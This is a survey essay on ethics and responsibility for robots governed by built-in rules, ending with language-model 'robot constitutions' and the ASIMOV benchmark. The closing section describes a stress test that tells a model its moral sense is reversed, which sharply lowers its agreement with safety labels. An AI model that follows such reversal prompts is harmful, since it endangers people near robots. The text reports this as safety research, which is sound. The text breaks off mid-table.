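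Louise Dennis and her colleagues used model checking on an autonomous aircraft that had to make ethical choices. Charisi and colleagues explain that the aircraft's decision-making software had a ranked list of principles, such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". Other components labelled each possible action with the principles it would violate, and the software used the ranking to choose the least unethical action. The researchers could verify that the software would never select a plan when a less unethical one was available.

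Nallur discusses a humanoid robot whose builders implemented a version of Asimov's laws by assigning negative values to outcomes that break them. He notes that a small change in the code, even a typing error, could completely reverse the robot's priorities. People reading the program might overlook a missing minus sign, but a model checker given the right property would find it. Fisher and colleagues consider verification a clear advantage of explicit rules over training a machine on examples, since a trained system may be unable to explain why its choices are moral.

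However, such a proof takes the interpretation as given. In the aircraft, the proof covers only what happens after other components have classified an action as harmful. If they classify it wrongly, or if the engineers understood "harm" too narrowly, the aircraft will choose the wrong action even though the proof is valid. Similarly, one can prove that LADYBIRD always stops above 0.05, but not that 0.05 is the right threshold. Nallur adds that the method assumes the designers have foreseen the context in which the machine operates.

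Writing a choice down in code also does not mean that anyone will examine it. In the discussion of the speed limit experiment, the legal scholar Harry Surden observed that the tax program TurboTax contains many judgements about tax law, which users and the American tax authority accept more or less without question. Bartolini and colleagues face a similar problem, because the legal experts who ought to check their formulas are unlikely to know the notation.

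Bendel's annotations are useful here because they are in ordinary words. He requires a moral annotation in the tree, allows others about cost and safety, and suggests printing them in the manual. A customer who would not understand "0.05" could read "we consider a dead ladybird as bad as nineteen needless stops" and find this ridiculous, or far too low. She could also read the note on spiders and ask why her neighbours' habits should be a reason to kill spiders. The designers would then have made ethical reflection, in Capurro's sense, easier for her.

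Bendel requires designers to state their reasons, but the reasons need not be good ones. The robot does not use them, so their value depends on whether someone with the authority to change the number reads them.

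## Situations the rules did not foresee, and who is responsible

However well designers document a threshold, they choose it with certain situations in mind, and the robot will meet others. In his answer to Weng, Capurro builds an argument on this:

1. Designers cannot foresee everything, so fixed rules suit only a selection of situations and can produce dilemmas outside it.
2. People are not bound to fixed rules, so they can respond creatively.
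3. People should therefore let robots act only where they can exclude the unforeseeable as far as possible.
4. Any dilemma that remains belongs to the people who fixed the rules.

Capurro writes of responsibility for robots that "it is our dilemma from the very moment we fix their rules of behavior". One could accept this conclusion without accepting his conclusion about where to use robots, and vice versa. He also concedes that a human decision might end just as tragically as a machine's.

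### What designers leave out

A general rule covers situations nobody imagined. A robot that stops for any solid object will stop for a grand piano in the corridor, even if its engineers never thought about pianos. The engineers select the features the robot responds to, and the rule fails when something else about the situation matters.

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In its 2019 final report, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But Uber's developers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing, and it labelled her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software disregarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her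 path.

People cross roads in the wrong place every day, so anyone could have foreseen this situation. Some gaps in a robot's rules are unavoidable because nobody can foresee everything, but others exist because nobody looked hard enough. Capurro's argument is a valid excuse only for gaps that careful people would also have left.

This was not a dilemma either, since the car should have braked. Capurro seems to call any mismatch between rules and situation a dilemma, whereas philosophers usually use the word for a choice between serious evils. Dilemmas in that sense can be foreseeable. For example, people have argued so often about whether a driverless car should hit five pedestrians or swerve into one that no car maker could claim not to have foreseen the choice.

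### People under time pressure

How creative people can be depends on how much time they have. The night nurse worried about a resident in the bathroom has a few minutes and can phone a colleague. A driver may have less than a second and may hit something before she understands what it is.

Even a few minutes may not be enough for a person to take over safely from an automated system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the crash of Air France Flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot could no longer work, and control passed to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. Pointing the nose down is the way to recover from a stall, and for some time the pilots had enough height to do it. But alarms were sounding, and the design of the controls kept each pilot from feeling what the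 other was doing. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and everyone on board died.

The pilots needed to follow a rule that pilots learn in training, not to be creative. Elish cites research that found people are bad at taking over at the last minute in an emergency, and that their skills decline when automation does the routine work. We cannot infer from one disaster how often people cope well, and she accepts that highly automated aircraft have made flying much safer overall. But if a robot does all the ordinary work and passes only the unusual cases to a human, that person will be out of practice and will have just been interrupted. Without time and information, that person can make little use of being free from fixed rules.

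### What Germany decided about dilemmas

In 2016 the German transport ministry (BMVI) appointed fourteen people to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the group, which included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. *Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI Ethics Commission, 2017) sets out their twenty rules.

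One rule gives human life priority over animals and property when harm is unavoidable. The members knew the rule could go wrong, because hitting a road tanker might cause an oil spill, and other damage to property might cut off a city's electricity. They adopted it anyway because engineers could implement it and it would prevent the most harm in most cases. They knowingly selected situations, as Capurro says rule-makers must.

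The members concluded that nobody can standardise a choice between one human life and another, or program it in a way that is ethically beyond question. Such a choice depends on the actual situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people in it. They imagined someone driving a car on a hillside road who can save children playing ahead only by going over the cliff. A programmer might settle this case correctly in advance, but she would be deciding about somebody else's death. Unlike Capurro's objection, this one would apply even if she had foreseen the situation.

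The BMVI Ethics Commission also held that a machine cannot replace a responsible driver who is capable of correct moral judgement. That seems to overestimate a driver who has a second to react. The Commission was more convincing when it noted that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be culpable, because a court can consider the circumstances afterwards. A programmer has months to decide and no reason to panic, so she cannot use the driver's excuse. This supports Capurro's view that the dilemma is the programmer's better than anything he says about creativity.

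For unavoidable accidents, the members prohibited any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental condition, but thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. They compared it to compulsory vaccination. Before anyone knows who will be harmed, a measure that reduces everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including those it later harms. If a rule lowered each road user's yearly risk of death from 5 in 100,000 to 3, everyone would have a reason to accept it. If it instead lowered the risk for passengers to 1 but raised it for pedestrians to 6, fewer people might die overall, but the pedestrians could reasonably object.

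However, the members refused to infer that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. They could not agree on what the car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it cannot save them all.

Germany's Act on autonomous driving, in force since 28 July 2021, turned part of this into law. A driverless vehicle must have a system that avoids and reduces harm, and when some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If lives are in danger whatever the vehicle does, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The Act does not expressly settle whether the system may consider how many lives are at risk, so manufacturers still have to take a position on the question that divided the commission.

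### Keeping robots where the rules fit

The Act also implements much of Capurro's advice about where robots should operate. A driverless vehicle may operate only in a defined area that the responsible state authority has approved. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which they intend an automated system to work. The BMVI Ethics Commission had described such limits by road type, speed range and surrounding conditions, and it listed restriction to controllable traffic as one way to prevent dilemmas. The French National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics (2022) similarly recommended that cars in automated mode use only predetermined, certified driving modes.

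According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, typical industrial robots follow completely defined scripts, with hardly any sensing and no learning. Factories have long prevented unforeseen situations by controlling the robots' surroundings. A nursing home could do the same for a robot that carries linen along a locked service corridor, but controlling residents' bedrooms that tightly would make them unfit for use as bedrooms.

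An authority can keep self-driving vehicles off motorways and out of fog, but it cannot rule out a mattress falling off a lorry. The Act therefore requires a vehicle that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule to put itself into a "minimal risk condition", which means stopping in as safe a place as possible with its hazard lights on. The vehicle then proposes a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor", who decides whether to permit it. For example, if a broken-down van blocks the lane and the centre line is solid, the vehicle stops and proposes to cross the line, which the supervisor can allow after looking at the data. This means that engineers do not have to write every exception in advance, and the supervisor can decide while the vehicle is stationary.

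But stopping safely also requires a judgement about the situation. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car struck her and stopped. It then pulled over, as it was designed to do after certain collisions, and dragged her about six metres. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, reported in 2024 that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car should have stayed still, but Cruise's engineers had good reasons to want a damaged car out of traffic.

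Restricting robots can also lead to deaths. The BMVI Ethics Commission would license automated driving if it does less harm than human driving, even if some risks remain. Suppose a car that nobody has tested in heavy snow would crash half as often there as people do. If we followed Capurro's advice, the car would not drive in snow, and some people would die who would otherwise have lived. But nobody can know that the car is safer in snow until someone has tested it there, so gradually expanding the conditions in which it may drive seems better than either banning it from snow permanently or allowing it there immediately.

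### Robots that keep learning

Capurro discusses fixed rules, but some robots change their rules during use. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can be held responsible for what such robots do. On his view, a person is responsible only for what she can control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine has control because she can learn from the manual what the machine will do. If the machine does something else, we blame the manufacturer. When a machine changes its own rules during use, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.

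In one of Matthias's examples, an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, experiments with its gait, learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child. Nobody programmed it to gallop. In another, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so Matthias thinks its maker must permit them. Society can either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

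If he is right, Capurro's second conclusion is doubtful, because nobody fixed the rule about galloping. Capurro's reasons for the first conclusion are less affected, because engineers still select situations when they choose a robot's training examples, and the robot may generalise badly to situations unlike those examples.

Marino and Tamburrini (2006) explain in *Learning robots and human responsibility* why even a mathematical guarantee would not remove this problem. In the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, one can sometimes prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a program will learn a rule whose error rate is at most ε. The proof assumes that the training examples and the later cases come from the same fixed probability distribution, which a manufacturer may be unable to check. It also covers only how often errors occur. If ε is 0.001 and a care robot goes through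 200 doors a day, it could make a mistake every five days on average. The mistake could be harmless, such as knocking twice, or it could be walking in on someone who is undressed.

Marino and Tamburrini agree with Matthias that people may be unable to predict a learning robot, but deny that this creates a responsibility gap. They think he applies the requirement of control too broadly. Courts have long held parents responsible for damage their children cause, pet owners for their animals and factory owners for their workers. Producers pay for some harms on the old principle that whoever profits from an activity should also bear its burdens. In such cases, society decides which risks are tolerable and who compensates the victims, without having to find anyone who controlled the outcome.

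This closes the gap for liability but does not settle whether anyone deserves blame. Marino and Tamburrini accept that a lack of control may rule out moral responsibility. Because Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of his argument, a legal solution can seem to answer all of it.

The moral gap is also smaller than Matthias suggests. Someone at the toy company decided to let the dog experiment in people's homes to save its battery, and did not limit its speed near children. That person could not predict the gallop, but could predict that a robot trying out new ways to move would eventually try a dangerous one. People are often responsible for harm of a kind they could foresee, even if they could not foresee the particular accident. Matthias grants that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, though he adds that there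 may have been no safer system to sell. The toy company did have a safer option, because it could have sold a dog that only walked.

The BMVI Ethics Commission took a similar view of cars. It distinguished systems that learn only during development from "self-learning" systems that keep learning in use, and wanted to keep self-learning out of safety-critical functions until its safety was certain enough. Self-learning could, for example, adapt a car to its owner's driving style.

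Sometimes nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm that occurred. In such cases, having written the rule does not seem enough to make someone blameworthy. Harm without a culprit is not new. Matthias himself describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost.

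Capurro's second conclusion is more plausible if it is about what people must do next. He says we should take responsibility for solving the dilemma. The toy company can have a duty to help the child, stop the other dogs from galloping and change the design, whether or not it did anything wrong. But "we" could mean the engineers, the company, the buyer or the state. In *Ethics and Robotics*, Capurro asked whether people can delegate responsibility for robots and whether institutions can be morally responsible, but he answered neither question. If everyone who helped set the rules shares the dilemma, each can wait for someone else to deal with it.

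### The person nearest the machine

In practice, people may find someone to blame too quickly. Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure over which she had limited control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology.

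Uber's test car had a safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Within days of the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Elish points out that the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time, were off while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

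The safety driver was partly to blame. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that she had been looking at her phone, and named this as the probable cause. But it also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little about safety drivers' tendency to stop paying attention. Companies should expect such lapses when they pay someone to watch a car drive itself for hours.

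Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish thinks it mattered that the operators could not see the malfunction, and that investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the story became public. She studies how people perceive blame, which may influence courts but differs from legal liability.

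Germany's technical supervisors could also become moral crumple zones, especially if one person has to oversee many vehicles and approves a manoeuvre after a brief look at the data. The night nurse could too, if the home tells her that the robot leaves all difficult cases to her. The BMVI Ethics Commission wanted vehicles to record whether the human or the system was in control. That would help in many disputes, but an accurate record that the driver took over one second before a crash would still direct attention to the wrong person. The commission therefore also wanted cars designed to make abrupt handovers almost unnecessary.

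### Who pays

The law can require someone to pay for harm without deciding who was morally at fault. In an abstract reproduced in Capurro's survey of roboethics, Asaro recommends using legal theory rather than moral theory to distribute responsibility in complex systems. He argues that the practical aim is to prevent robots from doing harm and to keep people from unjustly avoiding responsibility.

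EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) into national law. It covers products that companies put on the market after that date. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A company may therefore have to pay even if none of its engineers was at fault.

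Software counts as a product under the directive, whether a company sells it separately or inside a robot. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. Judges deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. The maker of the galloping dog therefore could not avoid liability merely by pointing out that nobody expected it to gallop.

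Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, provided that the cause was within their control. A manufacturer that can still update its care robots therefore remains liable for much of what happens after delivery.

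A manufacturer can still avoid liability for an unforeseen defect, but only if nobody could have discovered it with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. Member states may remove this defence. Because the test is the knowledge available to anyone, a company whose engineers had forgotten that people cross roads away from crossings could not use the defence.

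The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so the executive who missed his meeting would get nothing under it. An invasion of privacy is not enough for a claim either. If a care robot learned to leave its camera on and filmed a resident undressing, she would have to rely on another law, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, unless the experience made her ill.

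## What is lost when built-in rules are taken for ethics

When a robot follows every rule in its program and injures no one, its owners may conclude that they have taken care of the ethics. They may then stop asking whether they should have a robot at all and whether its rules are still good ones. They may also overlook what the rules leave out, and give the people who live with the robot no way to challenge it. Hardly anyone would say outright that a robot's settings are all there is to ethics, so these losses depend on what people neglect in practice, which is hard to measure.

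### Whether to build the robot

An engineer who asks which rules would make a care robot ethical has already assumed that the robot will be built. Even a perfect answer would leave open whether anyone should build it, just as good rules for boxing leave open whether people should box.

The ethicist Jason Borenstein and the roboticists Ronald Arkin and Alan Wagner have a grant from the US National Science Foundation to program humanoid robots to behave ethically towards people. In *A Metaethical Reflection*, they ask whether trying to do this is ethical.

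One project examines when a robot may deceive someone for that person's benefit. In one situation the robot plays a board game with a child, and in the other it teaches an older adult to sort pills into an organiser. The researchers surveyed laypeople and ethics experts, and are basing the program on their recommendations about how one human should treat another. If most respondents think an aunt may let a five-year-old win, engineers can turn that opinion into a rule about when the robot should lose on purpose. That would still leave open whether a robot should take the aunt's place.

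Borenstein and colleagues see a case for building ethics into robots. Nursing homes often cannot give residents individual attention, and a robot that only avoids bumping into people will not notice that someone is in danger or lonely. But people disagree about what is right, and a robot with more advanced reasoning may be less predictable. People also trust robots too much, even in simulated emergencies, and might leave serious decisions to them. The researchers conclude that programming robots to follow formal laws or codes may be justifiable, but that there are currently too many concerns about a robot that tries to reason about ethics like a human. Capurro could accept most of that, since it allows built-in rules and leaves reflection to people.

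Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, put the burden of proof on those who want machines to reason morally without a human's direct input. They argue that preventing harm, a common reason for building such machines, does not require moral reasoning. Lawn mowers have guards and lift doors have sensors, and nobody has proposed giving either of them moral reasoning. Another reason given is that engineers cannot predict everything complex robots will do, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where such robots work. They point out that the unpredictable moves of the Go program AlphaGo are no cause for worry, because it only plays Go. They also find it inconsistent to promote moral machines as a remedy for unpredictability and then ask the public to trust those machines. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that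 supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

Their most useful distinction is between putting a machine in a morally charged situation and giving it a moral role. Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls and uses the caller's speech and breathing to estimate the risk of a heart attack. Lives are at stake, but the human operator makes the decision. Somebody chose to divide the work this way, and a team that began by asking which moral rules Corti needed might never consider that choice.

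Eight machine ethicists and commentators answered the critics individually in Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*. Fabio Fossa argues that Corti has no moral role only because humans still do most of the job. In his view, people who fully automate a task that requires moral agency from humans, such as driving, also hand a moral role to the machine. They can forbid the technology, ignore the moral side of the task, or build in some sensitivity to it, and Fossa prefers the last option. Winfield agrees with the critics that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable, but thought a moratorium premature when only a few laboratory prototypes existed. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, consider the arguments on both sides and find strong reasons to continue developing such machines responsibly.

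The Andersons give the best reply, which is that refusing to build the robot also does moral harm. There are too few carers, and the harm would fall on an old person who wants to stay at home but may have nobody trained to help her.

This is an answer to the question of whether to build the robot, so it does not show that the question is pointless. The answer also depends on what happens after the robot arrives. In his survey of roboethics, Capurro quotes a Japanese think tank that expected robots to fill the jobs of 3.5 million people by 2025, save carers more than an hour a day and let people focus on more important things. He asks what those things would be. A nurse might spend the extra hour sitting with residents, or her manager might use it to give her a second ward.

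Some evidence suggests that organisations skip the question. *What is AI Ethics?* (Alpsancar, 2023) reports a study by Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, which found that several prominent statements of AI ethics treat AI as inevitable, so that society can only choose between an unregulated version and an ethical one. The study shows how organisations write about AI, but not how robotics companies decide what to build. A team that follows Dainow and Brey's procedure does have to begin with the question.

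### Who can change the rules

Capurro's comparison of moral rules to an immune system implies that the rules must be able to adapt. Customs adapt partly because the people who follow them forget them, bend them or object to them, so moving a rule from people into a machine removes one of the ways it can change. Suppose the night staff at a care home have always recorded each resident's trips to the bathroom. One nurse stops because it embarrasses people, her colleagues copy her, and within a year the custom has disappeared without anyone formally deciding to end it. A robot given the same job would have kept recording until someone changed its program.

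The comparison with immunology that Capurro offered Weng is weaker as an account of ethics, because a rule can protect a bad custom very effectively. People who reflect on a custom have to ask whether it deserves protection, a question immunologists do not ask about the body.

*Design for Value Change* (van de Poel, 2018) observes that writers on value sensitive design have paid little attention to how values change while people are adopting and using a technology. It classifies these changes and recommends dealing with them through technical features that provide adaptability, flexibility and robustness. For a care robot, adaptability might mean that engineers can replace the privacy settings without rebuilding the machine, and flexibility might mean that staff can find new uses for it. A robust design would remain acceptable if people's values changed. For example, a pressure mat that detects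 falls would still suit residents who came to want much more privacy than a camera allows.

Values sometimes change after a technology is in use. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* gives the example of social media, where fake news and political polarisation made truth and the prevention of harm new considerations in deciding which messages to allow. The argument for expecting the same with robots relies on analogy, but it is fairly strong because a care robot may be used for years in a home where the residents and staff keep changing.

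Better rules would not remove the need for revision. In *Even Angels Need the Rules*, the legal scholar Pagallo (2016) imagines "angelic robots" that are perfect moral agents. He reverses Kant's claim that even a nation of devils could set up a state if they were intelligent enough, and argues that even a nation of angels would need rules to coordinate. He borrows Hart's distinction between primary rules, which govern conduct, and secondary rules, which set out how people may create, change and abolish primary ones. Suppose two angelic robots meet in a narrow corridor and each wants to let the other pass. They need a convention about who goes first, and when the corridor is rebuilt, somebody needs the authority to change that convention.

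Pagallo also describes how the law can prevent people from learning which rules they need. If owners are strictly liable for whatever a robot does, they may not dare to test it in public, and lawmakers then lack the risk data they need to write better rules. Japan responded by creating special zones where the authorities relax certain rules so that researchers can test robots among ordinary people. The government approved the first zone in 2003, for Fukuoka and Kitakyushu. Early tests raised questions of traffic law, and later zones dealt with radio law and privacy. Pagallo shows that a government can use rules to find out which rules robots need, but he does not measure how well the zones worked.

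Defenders of built-in rules can reply that software is easier to revise than customs or laws. A parliament may take years to amend a statute, while a manufacturer can change a rule in every robot overnight, and the robots will not revert to the old one.

This is true, but it leaves open who decides on the update. Suppose the manufacturer discovers that relatives enjoy reading the robot's logs and starts sending them a summary every morning. Hundreds of homes then have a new custom that nobody in them chose. Parliaments are slow partly because other people get a chance to object. A home could ask for a similar chance in its contract. The manufacturer could repair a security fault at once but would need the home's consent before changing who sees the logs, and the residents could have the right to reverse the change. Without such secondary rules, only people who work for the manufacturer can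 revise the robot's morality.

### Disobeying and contesting a rule

In 2015 the Dutch legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt compared how law and technology regulate people. As Alpsancar describes it, the power of law in a democracy is legitimate because people regulate themselves by helping to make the laws through their representatives, and because they can disobey a law or contest it in court. Technology usually lacks these safeguards. No legislature votes on a device's default settings, the user can often do only what the device allows, and she may not know that there is a setting to complain about. Alpsancar gives the example of a person who ignores a red light to help someone lying in the road, which she can do because the light does not physically stop her.

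Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a couple drinking at home who get into an argument. The man becomes violent, and the woman runs to her car, which detects alcohol on her breath and will not start. If drunk driving were only illegal, she could drive anyway, and a court could decide afterwards whether the danger excused her. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the case to show how hard it is to program the right answer, since she might also crash and hurt somebody. Hildebrandt's comparison of laws with built-in rules shows another problem, which is that even if the lock is right in nearly every case, the driver cannot act on her knowledge that this one is different.

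They also imagine an elderly person who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. A refusal is a nuisance if she can walk to the kitchen, but if she cannot, the robot's rule determines what she may drink in her own home.

Disobedience is not always worth protecting. Most drunk drivers are not escaping from anyone, and their freedom to break the law does not benefit the people they might kill. A designer can also allow disobedience in some situations and prevent it in others. In a paper by Poulsen and colleagues, Adam Poulsen describes an autonomous wheelchair whose impatient user can take over the steering. If she is about to hit a person or an object, the chair locks the controls and drives itself again. Locking the controls seems right if she is heading for another resident. It is more doubtful if she is trying to push open a door with her footrest, and in that case she needs someone to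 complain to.

Hildebrandt's own remedy is "legal protection by design", which she distinguishes from using technology to enforce the law automatically. It means building the safeguards of law into technical systems, so that people have a say in the rules, can resist them and can contest in court how a system has treated them. A care robot designed this way might tell the resident which rule it was following when it refused the wine. It might also let her override rules that concern only herself and keep a record of the refusal, which she could show to someone with the power to change the rule. Engineers can therefore avoid the loss by designing machines that keep their rules open to challenge, although the record is useless if nobody at the home deals with complaints.

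Alpsancar considers the objection that it is unfair to hold a commercial product to the standards of a constitution, and answers that large technology companies now have power comparable to a state's. That answer does not fit a small robot maker very well. In a nursing home, it matters more that the resident did not choose the robot and may have nowhere else to live.

The evidence for this loss is thin. Hildebrandt's comparison is conceptual, and the breathalyser case is imaginary. They show what a locked rule prevents, but not how often people have a good reason to break one.

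Contesting a rule may be harder still when the robot comes from another culture. *An Intercultural Dialogue on Roboethics* (Nakada and Capurro, 2013) discusses differences between Japanese and Western views of robots. Capurro says that people can fix rules of human behaviour in a program and call the result a "robot morality". In his view, the program contains only part of its makers' "pre-understanding". By this he means the grasp of the world that people rely on before they put anything into words, which varies with their culture and traditions. People elsewhere who use the robot receive the rules without this background and had no say in them.

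Capurro thinks Western debates about robots spread to other cultures in the same way. People in these debates often start from an isolated subject who faces an external world, then ask whether a robot could become such a subject. He considers this irrelevant to Japan, where he thinks people understand themselves through the situation they share, which he and Nakada call *Ba* (place). If a resident in a Japanese home says that the robot spoils the atmosphere in the common room, a complaint form that has questions only about consent and data protection has no space for this.

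Claims about how a whole nation thinks need caution, and the dialogue offers a philosophical interpretation without survey evidence. Capurro's own survey quotes Hiroshi Kobayashi, the Tokyo professor who developed the robot Saya, as saying that it has no intelligence or identity and is "just a tool". A Western engineer might say the same. A manufacturer could offer different settings for different countries, but it would then be deciding what each country's customs are. Letting the people in each home change the settings would be better, since they may disagree among themselves as much as people from two different countries do.

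### When the robot passes every check

Alpsancar uses Hildebrandt's comparison to describe what companies do in the name of ethics. They set rules by publishing codes, follow them through value-oriented design, and check compliance through boards and audits. These activities roughly correspond to legislation, enforcement and the courts, but the industry controls all three. Alpsancar argues that each activity requires constant reflection, and that companies leave little room for it.

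By 2019 organisations had published more than 80 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, many with the same core principles. But people who agree on the word "fairness" may disagree about what is fair, and a developer can pick whichever principle suits a decision she has already made. Design teams often do not justify how they interpret a value. Review boards can also focus attention on a narrow question. For example, Meta's Oversight Board, a group of 40 outside experts, reviews decisions about which posts to remove, and critics say this distracts from how the company designs its newsfeed.

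A nursing home could have a similar problem. Every year an auditor confirms that the robot knocks, keeps its camera off in the bathroom and shows its logs only to nursing staff. But the nurses go into the bedrooms less often because the robot now makes the night rounds. A resident who used to chat with one of them at two in the morning now talks to nobody until breakfast. The audit does not record this loss, because the robot has broken no rule and the auditor's form has no item on conversation.

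Poulsen gives a similar example of a care robot that cannot work out that an elderly person needs company. He would design robots to adjust their care to each person's values. This might help the elderly person, but only because Poulsen had already noticed that loneliness mattered.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins suspect that much of machine ethics reduces ethics to safety. The Andersons deny this and say that ethics is about finding the best action, which may involve some harm. For example, a robot looking after a small child might rightly push him over to stop him running in front of a car. This is a good defence of their research, but it doesn't help a care home whose managers think a successful audit settles the ethical questions.

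In a 2020 article, Anaïs Rességuier and Rowena Rodrigues objected to treating ethics as a kind of law. They argue that ethics is a poor substitute for law and that companies can easily misuse it in this role. This is their reply to the common complaint that AI ethics is ineffective because nobody enforces its principles. They think that when ethics is treated as law, people neglect what it does well, such as paying fresh attention to what is new in a situation.

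The first part of their objection applies better to a company's code than to a robot, since nobody has to enforce a rule about knocking if the robot knocks every time. The second part may apply even more to robots, because people have little reason to think again about a rule that is never broken. When a nurse forgets to knock, people may argue about it and be reminded what knocking is for.

Some evidence from software companies supports the worry about compliance. Alpsancar describes a study of people who do ethics work in Silicon Valley. Metcalf, Moss and boyd, who did the study, found that companies created these jobs mainly to avoid a bad reputation, legal penalties and stricter regulation, and that the employees could not act against the company's commercial interests. This suggests that an ethics job can restrict the questions people ask, but it does not show that they would have asked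 more without the job. Robot makers may also differ from the companies in the study.

Compliance also prevents harm that reflection alone does not. Pagallo cites a count of 77 robot accidents in the United Kingdom in 2005, in which robots crushed people, hit them on the head and poured molten aluminium over them. It takes no moral reflection to see that such accidents are bad. The workers needed a barrier around the machine and an inspector to check that it was there. Similarly, the sensor in a lift door protects passengers even if its installer never thought about them. A thoughtful engineer who skips a safety test because she feels sure of her robot is more dangerous than a bored engineer who runs the test.

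The home should therefore insist on compliance first for known dangers. But an inspector can check only for harms that somebody has already recognised, and nobody had realised that the robot could take away the conversations at two in the morning. To find such harms, people have to look at what happens after the robot arrives. Alpsancar recommends treating the interpretation of a value as a hypothesis to test in use, and she reports van de Poel's proposal to treat introducing a new technology as a social experiment. A home could try the robot for three months under provisional rules, while nurses and residents note whatever changes, including things no rule covers. They would also need the right to send the robot back.

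## Robots that interpret written rules with language models

A nursing home that tries out a robot for three months will probably want to change the robot's rules several times, and few nurses can edit a decision tree. If a language model controls the robot, a nurse can write "knock before you enter, unless someone may be in danger", and the model works out what the rule requires at a particular door. This has only recently become possible. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall that roboticists in 2009 thought they could not build in Asimov's laws because nobody knew how to program English.

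A robot that interprets written rules with a language model is harder to reconcile with Capurro's view than LADYBIRD is. Its engineers don't have to replace the rule with a fixed threshold beforehand, and the robot seems to do some of the interpreting and applying that Capurro left to people.

### How a robot constitution works

A robot constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language that a robot's language model uses to choose or check actions. *AutoRT* (2024) describes an early one from Google DeepMind. A large model used images from the robots' cameras to propose tasks that suited the surroundings and the user's request, then assigned them to one or more robots. The developers put a constitution into the model's prompt and had the model criticise its own proposals. They had written the rules by hand, and Sermanet and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to cover rare dangers.

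Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, had models write the rules instead:

1. They take a photograph from the camera of a robot or a person doing everyday tasks in a home or office.
2. Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro suggests a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator makes the change.
3. Gemini imagines several contexts for the new picture and writes good, bad and neutral instructions for each. Picking up the chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot and wrong for a butler clearing the table.
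4. Gemini writes rules that would prevent the bad instructions, for example "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
5. A merging program goes through thousands of such rules. It adds a rule to the constitution only if the constitution does not already cover it and the addition creates no ethical conflict.

An engineer applies the constitution by putting its text before a question to the model. In one example, someone tells a robot chef to leave the kitchen while the stove is on. Gemini receives a picture, the instruction and 384 rules, and is asked whether the instruction breaks any of them. It answers yes, cites the rule about fire hazards, and suggests turning off the stove first. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that would check every instruction this way before it reached the robot's body, but they have not built the whole system.

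### What the ASIMOV scores measure

The same process produced a benchmark, ASIMOV. It contains the altered photographs, situations that Gemini derived from injury reports by about 100 American hospitals, and dilemmas from science fiction. Some questions can't be answered without the picture. For example, whether "place finger under this" is a bad idea depends on the object shown. The benchmark has almost three million instructions and actions, but people labelled only 1,140 of them. A model's "alignment" is the percentage of its verdicts that agree with those labels.

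Sermanet and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro in two modes. In adversary mode, they told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed, but that it still had to obey its constitution if it had one.

| Constitution | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
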